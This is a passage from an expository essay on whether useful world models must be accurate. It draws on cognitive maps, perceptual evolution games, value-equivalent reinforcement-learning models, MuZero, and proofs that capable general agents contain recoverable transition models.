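M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

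Here s is the animal's current location and s′ is any location, including s. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the animal is at s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an animal starting at s.

In the six-junction town, B and D are each one street from A. Suppose an agent always walks round the ring in the order A, B, C, F, E, D, and γ is 0.5. From A, it reaches B after one step and D after five. M(A, B) is about 0.51 and M(A, D) about 0.03, so the predictive map connects A to B 16 times as strongly as it connects A to D. If the agent starts walking the other way, these values will be wrong predictions until it relearns them. A map of distances would still be correct, because no street has changed. The accuracy of the agent's map after the change therefore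 depends on whether its target is the layout of the town or the agent's own future movements.

A successor representation therefore depends on the agent's policy, which a transition model does not.

Experiments have not yet cleanly separated the two readings of the hippocampus. *Our mental maps are distorted by changed boundaries*, in Norwegian SciTech News, reports that grid cells in rats lose their regular pattern in a trapezium-shaped room, especially at the narrow end, and that people's memory for positions in a virtual room of that shape is distorted in a similar way. According to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide, these distortions are consistent with a model of grid cells based on the successor representation. But walls could also distort an ordinary spatial map if the brain uses them to anchor its coordinates.

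Other evidence suggests that the hippocampus carries information about goals as well as layout. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that many place cells in rats fired more strongly when the rat was heading in a particular direction. Each cell's preferred directions pointed towards a spot in the maze. These spots clustered near the goal and moved when the experimenters moved the goal. In people, *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* found that routes to the same goal produced more similar hippocampal activity than routes to different goals, even when the routes overlapped equally.

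When food moves, a predictive map should change because the animal will now go to different places, while a pure record of the layout should stay the same. But the findings also fit a spatial map that works alongside signals about where to go, and Ormond and O'Keefe treat place and action as separate aspects of what the cells encode. A more decisive test would change an animal's habits without changing its surroundings or its goal, because only the predictive map should then become wrong.

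### From San Diego to Reno

We can learn about the form of a mental map, as well as its contents, from the errors people make. In 1978 Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego, California, to indicate the direction of Reno, Nevada. They tended to place it to the north-east, but it lies about 17 degrees west of north. The California coast slants so far to the north-west that San Diego is further east than Reno.

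Stevens and Coupe argued that people store locations in a hierarchy. People remember that San Diego is in California, that Reno is in Nevada, and that Nevada is east of California, and they infer the direction between the cities from the direction between the states. All three memories are correct, or nearly so, but the inference is unreliable.

Another explanation is that people have a picture of the whole region but have straightened the slanting coast so that it runs north and south. In 1981 the psychologist Barbara Tversky showed that people's memories of maps contain errors like this, and that warning people didn't prevent them. A single wrong answer about Reno could therefore come from either a straightened picture or an inference from the states. But Stevens and Coupe also found errors with invented maps that had boundaries, which supports the hierarchy because participants had no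 earlier picture of those places.

### A maze with wormholes

Virtual reality allows a stronger test, because experimenters can build places that no flat map could depict correctly. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues distinguish three forms that knowledge of a place might take. A Euclidean map gives every location a position in one coordinate system, so all distances and angles are consistent. A topological graph records only which places are connected. A labelled graph adds approximate path lengths and junction angles, but these need not be consistent with one another. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) had already reported evidence against a purely topological graph. People took detours they had never travelled, and when two routes had the same number of connections, they usually chose the shorter.

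Warren and colleagues had people wear a headset and walk through a virtual hedge maze 11 metres square. The maze contained eight objects and two invisible "wormholes". Each wormhole moved anyone who walked through it to another part of the maze, 6 or 10 metres away, and turned them by 90 degrees. The view there matched the one they had just left. All participants also learned to walk from a home location to each object by paths without wormholes, which gave them enough information to place the objects on a normal map. For the test, the experimenters led them to one object, made the maze disappear and asked them to walk straight to another.

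If people used a Euclidean map built from the paths home, the wormholes shouldn't have affected their direction. If they added up the lengths and turns along a route through a wormhole, they should have been off by about 45 degrees. Their average error was 37 degrees in one experiment and 41 in the other. Objects near wormholes also changed order relative to their neighbours in 66% of cases. The impossible maze was barely harder to learn than an ordinary one. In the first experiment, seven people failed to learn it, compared with six for a version without wormholes. *Metric information in cognitive maps* reports that only one of 50 people noticed anything odd about the space.

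Warren and colleagues concluded that people have a labelled graph, which their data favoured by more than 100 to one over a Euclidean map of the true positions. *Metric information in cognitive maps* instead built a distorted Euclidean map, the flat layout that came closest to fitting all the lengths and angles in the graph. This map predicted the participants' shortcuts as well as the graph did. But in another pointing task with wormholes, a model that let separate regions rotate independently fitted better than a single distorted layout (Glennerster, 2020, *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*).

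*Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence for a flat map. Sixty-four people walked between two virtual rooms that were side by side. For half of them, the rooms overlapped by a metre, so that together they were larger than the space that contained them. Nobody noticed. When these participants later arranged the objects on a plan, they left out the overlap. They also placed each room's four objects nearly in a square, although the objects had formed a clear oblong. Their plans matched the ordinary rooms, which they had never seen, better than the overlapping rooms they had walked through.

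Their pointing was also less accurate, with an average error of 45 degrees compared with 17 for people who had learned the ordinary rooms. The error was largest, at 82 degrees, for questions whose correct answers were nearly opposite in the two layouts. McAvan and McNamara see this as a further sign of a wrong but consistent map. But random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees, so people with no settled idea of the direction might also have given those answers.

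The plans are better evidence, though the task may have helped produce them. Participants had to put all eight objects on one flat screen, which encourages a consistent layout even in someone who doesn't have one in mind. They had earlier walked to the remembered positions of hidden objects with an average error of 34 centimetres, close to the 32 centimetres in the ordinary rooms. They could have known each room well and worked out an overall plan only when asked to draw it.

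The two mazes also differed in how much people could see. Warren's participants saw one object at a time between hedges, while McAvan and McNamara's could see a whole room. People may form a consistent map of what they can see at once and a looser graph of places they have to walk between. Impossible spaces may also change how people navigate. McAvan and McNamara note that in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, people in mazes without wormholes chose routes as if by shortest distance, whereas people in mazes with wormholes tended to repeat choices that had worked before.

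### Right connections, wrong geometry

If people do use labelled graphs, a person's mental map can be right about every connection but wrong about distances and angles. A traveller with such a map could find a route between any two places and take a detour round a closed street, but her shortcuts across open ground would be unreliable. Her map would get a perfect score on a test of connections but might get a poor one on a test of directions.

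A labelled graph can even give two different directions for the same shortcut. Suppose a traveller remembers a square block with sides of 100 metres. She remembers the four right angles and three of the lengths correctly, but thinks the west side is 120 metres long. She could work out the direction from the south-west corner to the north-east corner by adding up the south and east sides, which gives 45 degrees north of east, or the west and north sides, which gives about 50 degrees. No flat drawing has these four lengths and four right angles, so we can't measure her error by laying her map over the town. We can only compare each label with the street or corner it describes, or each shortcut with the true direction.

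On a Euclidean map, she would get the same direction whichever way she worked it out, even if it was wrong. But a map with that consistency can't represent the wormhole maze correctly, because the distances and turns people experienced there don't all fit on a plane. Some of the map's mistakes are therefore what Cummins calls forced errors. A labelled graph could record all those distances and turns accurately, but its user would still go the wrong way when the hedges disappeared.

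## Whether a useful model has to be an accurate one

A mental map that has the connections between streets right but their angles wrong is not fully accurate, but it is still useful for following those streets. Some researchers go further and argue that usefulness, not accuracy, matters in a world model. Their arguments draw on the philosophy of science, evolution and the design of agents that plan.

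### Adequate for a purpose

The philosophical argument comes from Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, who defends a view called pragmatic inferentialism. On this view, something represents a target for a user if it is adequate for drawing the inferences about the target that the user needs. A person might arrange a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table to show where three Lithuanian cities lie. The pepper mill stands for Kaunas during that conversation, and it makes no sense to ask whether it really represents Kaunas apart from this use. The argument can be set out as follows:

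1. A model represents a target if it lets its user draw useful inferences about the target.
2. A model can do this even if it leaves out or distorts much of the target.
3. So accuracy is not what makes a model a representation. It is something a user may or may not need, depending on the purpose.

The support for the second premise comes from science. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, are too simplified to be true of real animals. They are still useful, and economists have applied them to quite different subjects. Adding detail might even hide the relationship a scientist wants to study.

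A rat can't declare what its map is about, as a scientist can with her equations, so Pesonen argues that the rat's activity determines this instead. An agent acquires a model by pursuing goals in some setting. Its brain selects a model that fits the available cues, uses it to predict the results of actions, and replaces it if the predictions keep failing.

This argument doesn't rule out that a model has to be accurate to be of much use, even if it can count as a representation whatever its accuracy. Pesonen accepts something close to this, namely that in practice a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing some important aspect of its target, such as its causal structure. For example, if the pepper mill is on the wrong side of the saltshaker, the listener will set off for Kaunas in the wrong direction.

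It is less clear how a pragmatist should treat errors that have not yet mattered. An agent that only travels from A to C never uses the false street its map shows between B and E, so the map is adequate for its purpose. The map has no fault if we count only the inferences the agent actually draws, but it is already wrong if we also count those it would draw if it had to reach E. It is better to count both, because a fault already in the map would explain why the agent met a wall on its first trip to E. But a pragmatist who counts both agrees with the defender of accuracy about which maps are faulty.

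### Perception as an interface

Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash make a bolder claim in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015). They compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue, rectangular icon lets someone open a file, although the file is neither blue nor rectangular, and a display of the computer's voltages would only get in her way. They think that the objects we see, and even space and time, are like icons. Their argument is roughly this:

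1. Natural selection favours perceptual systems that help animals survive and reproduce, whether or not those systems are accurate.
2. In simulated evolution, systems tuned to fitness usually drive out systems tuned to the truth.
3. So our own perceptual systems probably evolved to guide useful behaviour without showing us the world as it is.

The second premise comes from games in which simulated animals compete for resources. The results depend heavily on the payoffs, which need not rise steadily with the amount of a resource, since an animal can die from too much water or too little.

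Suppose waterholes contain anything from 0 to 100 units of water, all amounts equally likely. A waterhole is worth 10 to an animal if it contains between 25 and 75 units, and nothing otherwise. The animal has to choose between two waterholes, and its eyes can produce only two signals. An animal tuned to the truth sees "little" below 50 units and "a lot" above. Half the waterholes in each category are worth 10, so the signals don't help it choose, and it averages 5. An animal tuned to fitness sees "good" if a waterhole is worth 10 and "bad" if it is worth nothing. It gets 10 unless both waterholes are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5 and its descendants will take over the population.

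In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues proved that if a perceptual system has n possible signals, the chance that the fitness strategy beats the truth strategy is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is 78% for 10 signals and approaches 100% as n grows.

This chance is calculated over all possible payoffs, however erratic, but in nature similar amounts of water usually have similar effects. The theorem also puts the truth strategy at a disadvantage by having the animal settle on the single most probable state of the world and choose as if that state were certain. An animal that instead kept track of every possible state and weighed the payoff of each would choose as well as its rival. In the waterhole example, the truth strategy loses only because the animal has too few signals. With four signals, one for each quarter of the range,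 an animal tuned to the truth could pick out the two middle quarters and would also average 7.5.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), the philosopher Manolo Martínez argued that the result applies only to animals that respond to a single cue. Whether to approach a waterhole may depend on the water level, the animal's thirst and whether a lion is nearby. He argued that an animal that has to combine information from several sources does best by first working out how things are.

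Other critics say that the theory undermines itself, because our evidence for evolution comes from perception. Hoffman answers that he relies only on the abstract logic of selection, which doesn't require that animals and waterholes exist as we see them. That may protect the mathematics from the objection. But to apply the mathematics to human eyes, he needs to know that our ancestors faced payoffs like those in the games, and he can't learn that from abstract logic.

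### Models that only get the values right

The interface theory is mainly about state encodings, since it concerns how animals perceive their present surroundings. Computer scientists have made a similar argument about transition models. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy, with later rewards counting for less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should build models to get values right instead of trying to predict everything. Their case implies the following argument:

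1. An agent that plans by comparing values needs its model only to get those values right.
2. Models that predict different consequences can give the same values.
3. So a model can be as good for planning as a perfect one and still be wrong about the consequences of actions.

Suppose a tram goes to the harbour with probability 0.8 and to the market with probability 0.2, but an agent's model swaps the two probabilities. The agent wants lunch, which is worth 5 at either place. Using its model, the agent calculates the value of taking the tram as 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, which is correct.

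The formal definition uses the Bellman operator, a calculation that many planning methods repeat until they arrive at the values. It starts with a function v that gives every state a score, and works out a new score for each state s:

T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action the policy chooses in s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The new score is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they produce the same new scores for every pairing of a policy with a scoring function. The true model of the tram and the swapped one are equivalent for any function that scores the harbour and the market equally.

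Grimm and colleagues also show that training a model for accuracy can make it less useful. A small model trained to match the observed transitions as closely as possible may use up its limited capacity on details that don't affect reward. They prove that it can then get values wrong even when another model of the same size would get them exactly right. In their experiments on simple tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, models trained to get values right generally led to better policies than models trained to match transitions, especially when the models had little capacity.

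*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considered models that give the correct long-run value for every possible policy. Models other than the true one can meet this requirement. In one such model of the four rooms, an agent repeatedly moves diagonally, which is impossible in the real rooms. The model's mistakes balance out, so a planner that uses it will still find a policy that is best in the real rooms. The model is therefore perfectly useful despite being wrong about what actions do, but only for the one set of rewards it was built for.

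### What MuZero's model gets right

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of each game, but MuZero has to learn a model. Its encoder turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, its dynamics component predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third component uses a hidden state to estimate the value of the position and which moves are worth considering. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

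Training improves only MuZero's predictions of reward, value and policy. Its hidden states don't have to match the board, so it can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that work best for planning. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

MuZero succeeds with a model that its designers didn't train to be accurate, but the model could still be accurate. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game, to see what those states contain. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures showed the stones clearly after a few predicted moves but were blurred by the 20th. The pictures were worse in three Atari games, including Breakout, where the ball was missing even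 before the model predicted anything.

The extra network complicates the result because training rewarded these versions for hidden states that could be turned into pictures, so the original MuZero may keep less information about the board. But the extra training made little overall difference to how well MuZero played, with slight gains in the board games and mixed results on Atari. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to predict what it would observe made the model slightly more accurate without changing its behaviour in any important way. Both findings support the claim that some kinds of accuracy add little to a model's usefulness for a fixed task.

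MuZero's model doesn't get all the values right either. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of MuZero agents on Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions produced. Predictions a step or two ahead were nearly perfect, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent followed its own policy. The errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take.

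Jinke He and colleagues found part of the explanation for how MuZero plans well despite its model's errors. They removed the learned policy's influence on the search, so that the search considered all moves equally, and replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with simulated play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. Planning then failed completely in Breakout and the landing task, and in pole balancing it did much worse than planning with the true rules. The agent did better when the learned policy guided the search, because the policy steered it towards familiar actions, for which the model's predictions are more accurate. Guei and colleagues add that searching can make up for some of the model's errors, although very large searches can make play worse.

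MuZero's model is useful where its predictions of value are fairly accurate, and the rest of the system mostly keeps the search there. It is therefore a poor example of a model that is useful despite being inaccurate in every respect. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 100 times as long to search as it had during training, and it still played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules. On Atari, longer searches soon stopped helping. They suggest this may be because the model is less accurate there.

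### When the goal changes

The reward stayed the same in all these tests. Suppose the agent by the tram stop now wants fresh fish instead of lunch, and fish is worth 5 at the harbour but only 1 at the market. The true value of taking the tram is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, but the agent's model gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If the agent could instead walk to a fishmonger worth 3, it would walk, and on average it would get 1.2 less than if it had taken the tram.

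In general, if p is the true probability of reaching the harbour, q is the model's estimate of it, and u and w are the values of the harbour and the other place, then the model's value is wrong by (p − q)(u − w). Here the size of that error is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The model was already wrong about the tram when the two places were worth the same, but the mistake had no effect then because u − w was zero.

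Marlene Berke and colleagues made a similar point against the interface theory in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). A person may want a stick for kindling one day and as a weapon the next, but it looks the same to her both times. One perceptual system has to serve both goals. In their simulations of evolution, the difference between systems tuned to fitness and systems tuned to the truth disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

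The waterholes show how this can happen. Suppose the animal sometimes wants to bathe, for which more water is always better. Signals that mean only "good to drink" or "bad to drink" are no help, because both kinds of waterhole contain 50 units on average. To serve both goals, the animal needs to know whether a waterhole is good to drink from and whether it is more than half full. There are four combinations of answers:

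| | Less than half full | More than half full |
|---|---|---|
| Good to drink | 25–50 units | 50–75 units |
| Bad to drink | 0–25 units | 75–100 units |

An animal tuned to the truth would see these same four quarters. Selection for two kinds of usefulness has produced a perceptual system that represents the amount of water accurately to the nearest quarter.

### How varied the goals have to be

The number of goals matters less than how they differ. Suppose another tram ends at the harbour, the market or the museum with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the agent's model gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the three places are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the agent, the true and modelled expected values are both 1.3, although all three of the model's probabilities are wrong. Values of 4, 2 and 0 wouldn't expose the mistake, because they only double the first set. But if the agent wants something found only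 at the market, and worth 1, the true expected value is 0.3 and the model gives 0.1. For an action with n possible outcomes, a model that gives the exact expected values for n − 1 suitably different goals must have every probability right.

The same reasoning applies to a whole transition model. Suppose an agent in the six-junction town can try to go north, south, east or west from any junction. A model that allows for chance must then contain 24 lists of six probabilities, or 120 independent numbers, since each list adds up to 1. If we score B as 1 and every other junction as 0, the expected score after an action is the probability of arriving at B. Getting this right for every action at every junction fixes 24 of the 120 numbers, and doing the same for five different junctions fixes them all. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies and scoring functions narrows the set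 of adequate models until only the true one is left.

This seems to conflict with the model of the four rooms, which had the right values for every policy and still allowed diagonal moves. But that test varied the agent's policy while keeping its rewards the same. Varying the rewards as well would expose the diagonal moves. If the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it visits a certain place and nothing otherwise, the value of being somewhere is the expected discounted number of visits from there, which is an entry in the successor representation M. A model that gives the right values for such a goal at every place must have the whole of M right for that policy, and M determines the transition probabilities P:

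P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

where I is the identity matrix. If the model passes for enough policies to include every action in every place, all its transitions are correct. So an agent's model is under much more pressure to be accurate if the agent has to pursue many goals than if it only has to pursue one goal in many ways.

The calculation requires exactly the right values, even for actions the agent would never take. In practice, an agent only needs to make the right choices. If the fishmonger were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the agent with the swapped model would rightly take the tram, and nothing would reveal its mistake. A separate theorem about agents with many goals concerns how much an agent's choices alone can prove about its model.

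The reply from changing goals also assumes that one model serves all of them. Pesonen cites evidence that people learn different predictive models for different tasks and switch between them. An agent could have one model for lunch and another for fish, each giving the right values for its own goal and the wrong ones for the other. Both models would be useful, though neither would be accurate. But this works only for goals the agent has already had a chance to learn a model for. When it first wants something new, it has to rely on a model it acquired for another purpose, and accuracy about where the tram goes will help whatever the new goal is.

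A pragmatist could accept all this and say that the better model is just adequate for more purposes. In the tram example, the accurate model is also the one adequate for more purposes, because only the true probabilities give the right value for both lunch and fish. But if an agent chooses correctly the first time it wants fish, its model's having the right probabilities helps explain why, while calling the model adequate for buying fish only repeats that it worked.

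Even so, changing goals favour accuracy only about things that affect success at some goal. Grimm and colleagues prove that if part of the environment never affects the value of any policy under consideration, a model can predict anything about that part and still give the right values. If an agent's goals never depend on the colour of the trams, its model could wrongly predict a red tram every day, and success at those goals would neither reveal nor correct the error.

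This matters for how engineers evaluate world models. Chu and colleagues propose measuring a model's value by the quality of the decisions an agent makes with it. This is a sensible test of usefulness, and it also tests accuracy to the extent that the decisions serve different goals, especially goals not used to train the model.

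## What successful behaviour proves about an agent's model

If a model gives exactly the right values for enough different goals, all its transition probabilities must be right. But an investigator usually sees only an agent's choices, not the values behind them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that when an agent achieves a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm can work out the transition model of its environment from the agent's policy alone. This doesn't settle whether the agent itself represents its environment, because an investigator may be able to calculate something from an agent's behaviour that no part of the agent represents.

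### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a governor does for a steam engine.

Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this assignment of actions to states as a model of the system.

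The theorem allows a regulator to do the same thing in every state. If a valve left half open keeps a tank at a steady level in all weathers, a regulator that never touches the valve is a good one. Its "model" is the same for every state and can't be used to predict anything. A theorem would need a stricter definition of a model and a more demanding kind of success to support Conant and Ashby's title.

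### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees which state it is in. They also assume that the transition probabilities never change and depend only on the present state and action.

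The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and some can be met by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has depth 3.

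An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

### Betting on a drawbridge

In the proof, an investigator offers the agent a bet. Suppose the street from A to B in the six-junction town has a drawbridge. Whenever an agent at A tries to go east, it reaches B with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays at A. The investigator, who doesn't know this probability, gives the agent a goal with two options. Both require it to try the bridge 100 times, returning to A after each crossing. The first option succeeds if the agent gets across at most k times, and the second if it does so more than k times. The agent must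 choose an option with its first move, for instance north for "at most k" and south for "more than k".

After that move, the agent can't change the odds. It can always get back to A, since the goal has no time limit, and the bridge lets it across 30% of the time whatever it does. Its chance of success therefore depends on which option it chose. If X is the number of crossings, then

P(X = r) = [100! / (r! (100 − r)!)] × 0.3ʳ × 0.7¹⁰⁰⁻ʳ

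The chance of at most 29 crossings is about 46%, and the chance of at most 30 is about 55%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29, and "at most k" from 30 onwards. The investigator increases k one step at a time until the agent switches. She then subtracts a half from that k and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.295. She can recover the whole transition model by doing the same for every junction, direction and outcome.

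The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the worse option only when that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it must still switch somewhere between 28 and 32. An agent that chose "more than 40" would succeed only about 1% of the time, when the other option would have succeeded 99% of the time.

Each try adds two steps to the goal, one to reach A and go east and one for the outcome. The first move adds another, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

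|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

At depth 1,001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could reveals as much about its model as a perfect agent does at depth 101. With so many tries, one option is usually hundreds of times more likely to succeed than the other, so even a very unreliable agent has to choose the right one. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

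### Rare events and short-sighted agents

In the last row of the table, the possible error is larger than the probability. If the chance of crossing is 1%, the agent will not cross at all in 50 tries about 60% of the time. A perfect agent therefore chooses "at most k" even when k is 0, as it would if crossing were impossible. Any probability below about 1.4% leads to the same choices. An agent could therefore do as well as possible on all these goals even if its model assumed that a rare accident never happens. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon may need to learn only the more common transitions.

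They also prove that an agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability if the agent is completely short-sighted, meaning it is only good at goals that it must achieve with its very next step. This is because its actions could all have the same effect. If all four directions led to B with the same probability, every choice would be equally good for reaching B, so the agent's choice couldn't show whether that probability was 0.1 or 0.9.

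Richens and colleagues conclude that short-sighted agents need no world model. This is true on their definition, but such an agent may still need to know something about its environment. Suppose going east leads to B nine times out of ten, and going south leads there one time in ten. A perfect short-sighted agent that wants to reach B must go east, so it has to know which direction is better. It doesn't have to know how likely each direction is to work, which a transition model would also include.

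### An experiment with 20 states

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the algorithm to query the agents about goals of various depths.

With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low enough. This is encouraging, since no real agent is likely to have a low failure rate on every goal.

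The error fell by less and less as goals got deeper. For the most experienced agents, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For the least experienced, it hardly changed between depth 50 and depth 600. This is probably because the agents' own knowledge was inaccurate, and deeper goals could only reveal that knowledge more exactly.

The experiment tests the algorithm, but not the claim that capable agents acquire a model even if nobody gives them one. Richens and colleagues gave these agents an explicit model to plan with and hid it from the algorithm. Recovering an accurate model from an agent built without one would be more surprising.

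### Agents that choose at random

The original proof requires a deterministic agent that sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. For agents that sometimes choose at random, the proof needs δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over each bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the drawbridge. Below that limit, the investigator can look for the k at which the agent starts to favour "at most k". The guarantee is weaker, however. With 50 tries, δ = 0 and P = 0.5, the error could be as large as 0.11 instead of 0.07.

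Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The original goals allow the crossings to come in any order, so each goal combines an enormous number of sequences. Each of his goals offers only two sequences, for instance crossing on the next try or failing on the next s tries in a row. With P = 0.3, the chance of one crossing is 0.3, while the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343 and of four is 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one crossing, but one crossing to four failures. These two choices alone show that P lies between about 0.276 and 0.318.

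His result for agents that can't see everything is stranger, because it holds even if every junction looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. Such an agent can still win its bets by choosing the right first move and then wandering at random, because it will eventually try the bridge often enough. Its policy would contain an accurate transition model even though it had no useful state encoding. The agent could also achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had.

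Cifuentes points out that the result depends on defining the goals by the agent's true location. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, the agent could succeed without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

### What an agent has to remember

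Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this oddity by having agents bet on what they will observe. Given what has happened so far, the agent bets on whether a certain observation would follow a certain sequence of actions. Nayebi also assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. If the chance of the observation is m above or below one half, and the agent bets the wrong way with probability w, it falls short of the best possible result by a proportion

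δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent with δ = 0.05 can bet the wrong way at most 5.6% of the time when the odds are 90 to 10, but up to 27.5% of the time when they are 55 to 45. Success therefore shows that an agent usually gets the clear cases right, but reveals little about the close ones. The correct answer must also vary from bet to bet. Otherwise an agent could succeed by always giving the same answer, like the regulator that never moves its valve.

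These bets can show that an agent has a state encoding. In the six-junction town, B and E look alike, since each has one street leading west and one leading east. Suppose the agent has to bet on whether it would find a street leading north after going one street east. It would from E but not from B. An agent that remembers nothing about how it got there must bet the same way at both, so it will be right only half the time on average. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with a good enough betting record can't have the same memory state after two histories that clearly call for opposite bets.

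A single bet of this kind doesn't show how likely the observation is, because the best choice is the same at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the investigator raises the lottery's chance of winning, the agent switches to the lottery once that chance exceeds the chance of the observation. With perfect choices and ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

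Nayebi also offers a reason why different systems might develop similar representations. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and their memories contain no distinctions that the bets don't require, then their memory states must match one to one. This supports part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but only for agents that face the same bets.

### One goal or one habit

All these results depend on giving an agent many different goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves how little we can learn from an agent that is perfect at just one. If the environment has n states and the agent has m actions, knowing the agent's best policy gives us exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for a very broad class of rewards, but it assumes that we start out considering all possible transition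 probabilities equally likely.

In the six-junction town, the policy specifies which of four directions is best at each junction, which amounts to 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 bits. The town's transition model has 120 independent probabilities, so the policy provides a tenth of a bit for each. An agent that is perfect at getting to F may therefore have a policy that contains only a tiny part of a world model.

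An agent with fixed habits may also need a much smaller model than its environment seems to require. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden coin. The agent can toss the coin again or leave it alone, and after each action it gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. If each reading is right 80% of the time, one reading of heads makes heads 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and three make it 98% likely. A model that covers everything the agent could do needs infinitely many states, because the agent could keep taking readings forever.

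Suppose, though, that the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice. It can then reach only a few of those states of evidence. Baltieri and colleagues show that a model restricted to what this agent can meet needs only six states, one of which stands for any action the agent never takes at that point. Everything this small model predicts about the coin is correct, but the model is no help if the agent changes its habits. An investigator who finds six states inside the agent shouldn't conclude that its model of the coin is wrong, because the small model, unlike the large one, is meant to cover only what this agent can meet.

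### New surroundings and other possible outcomes

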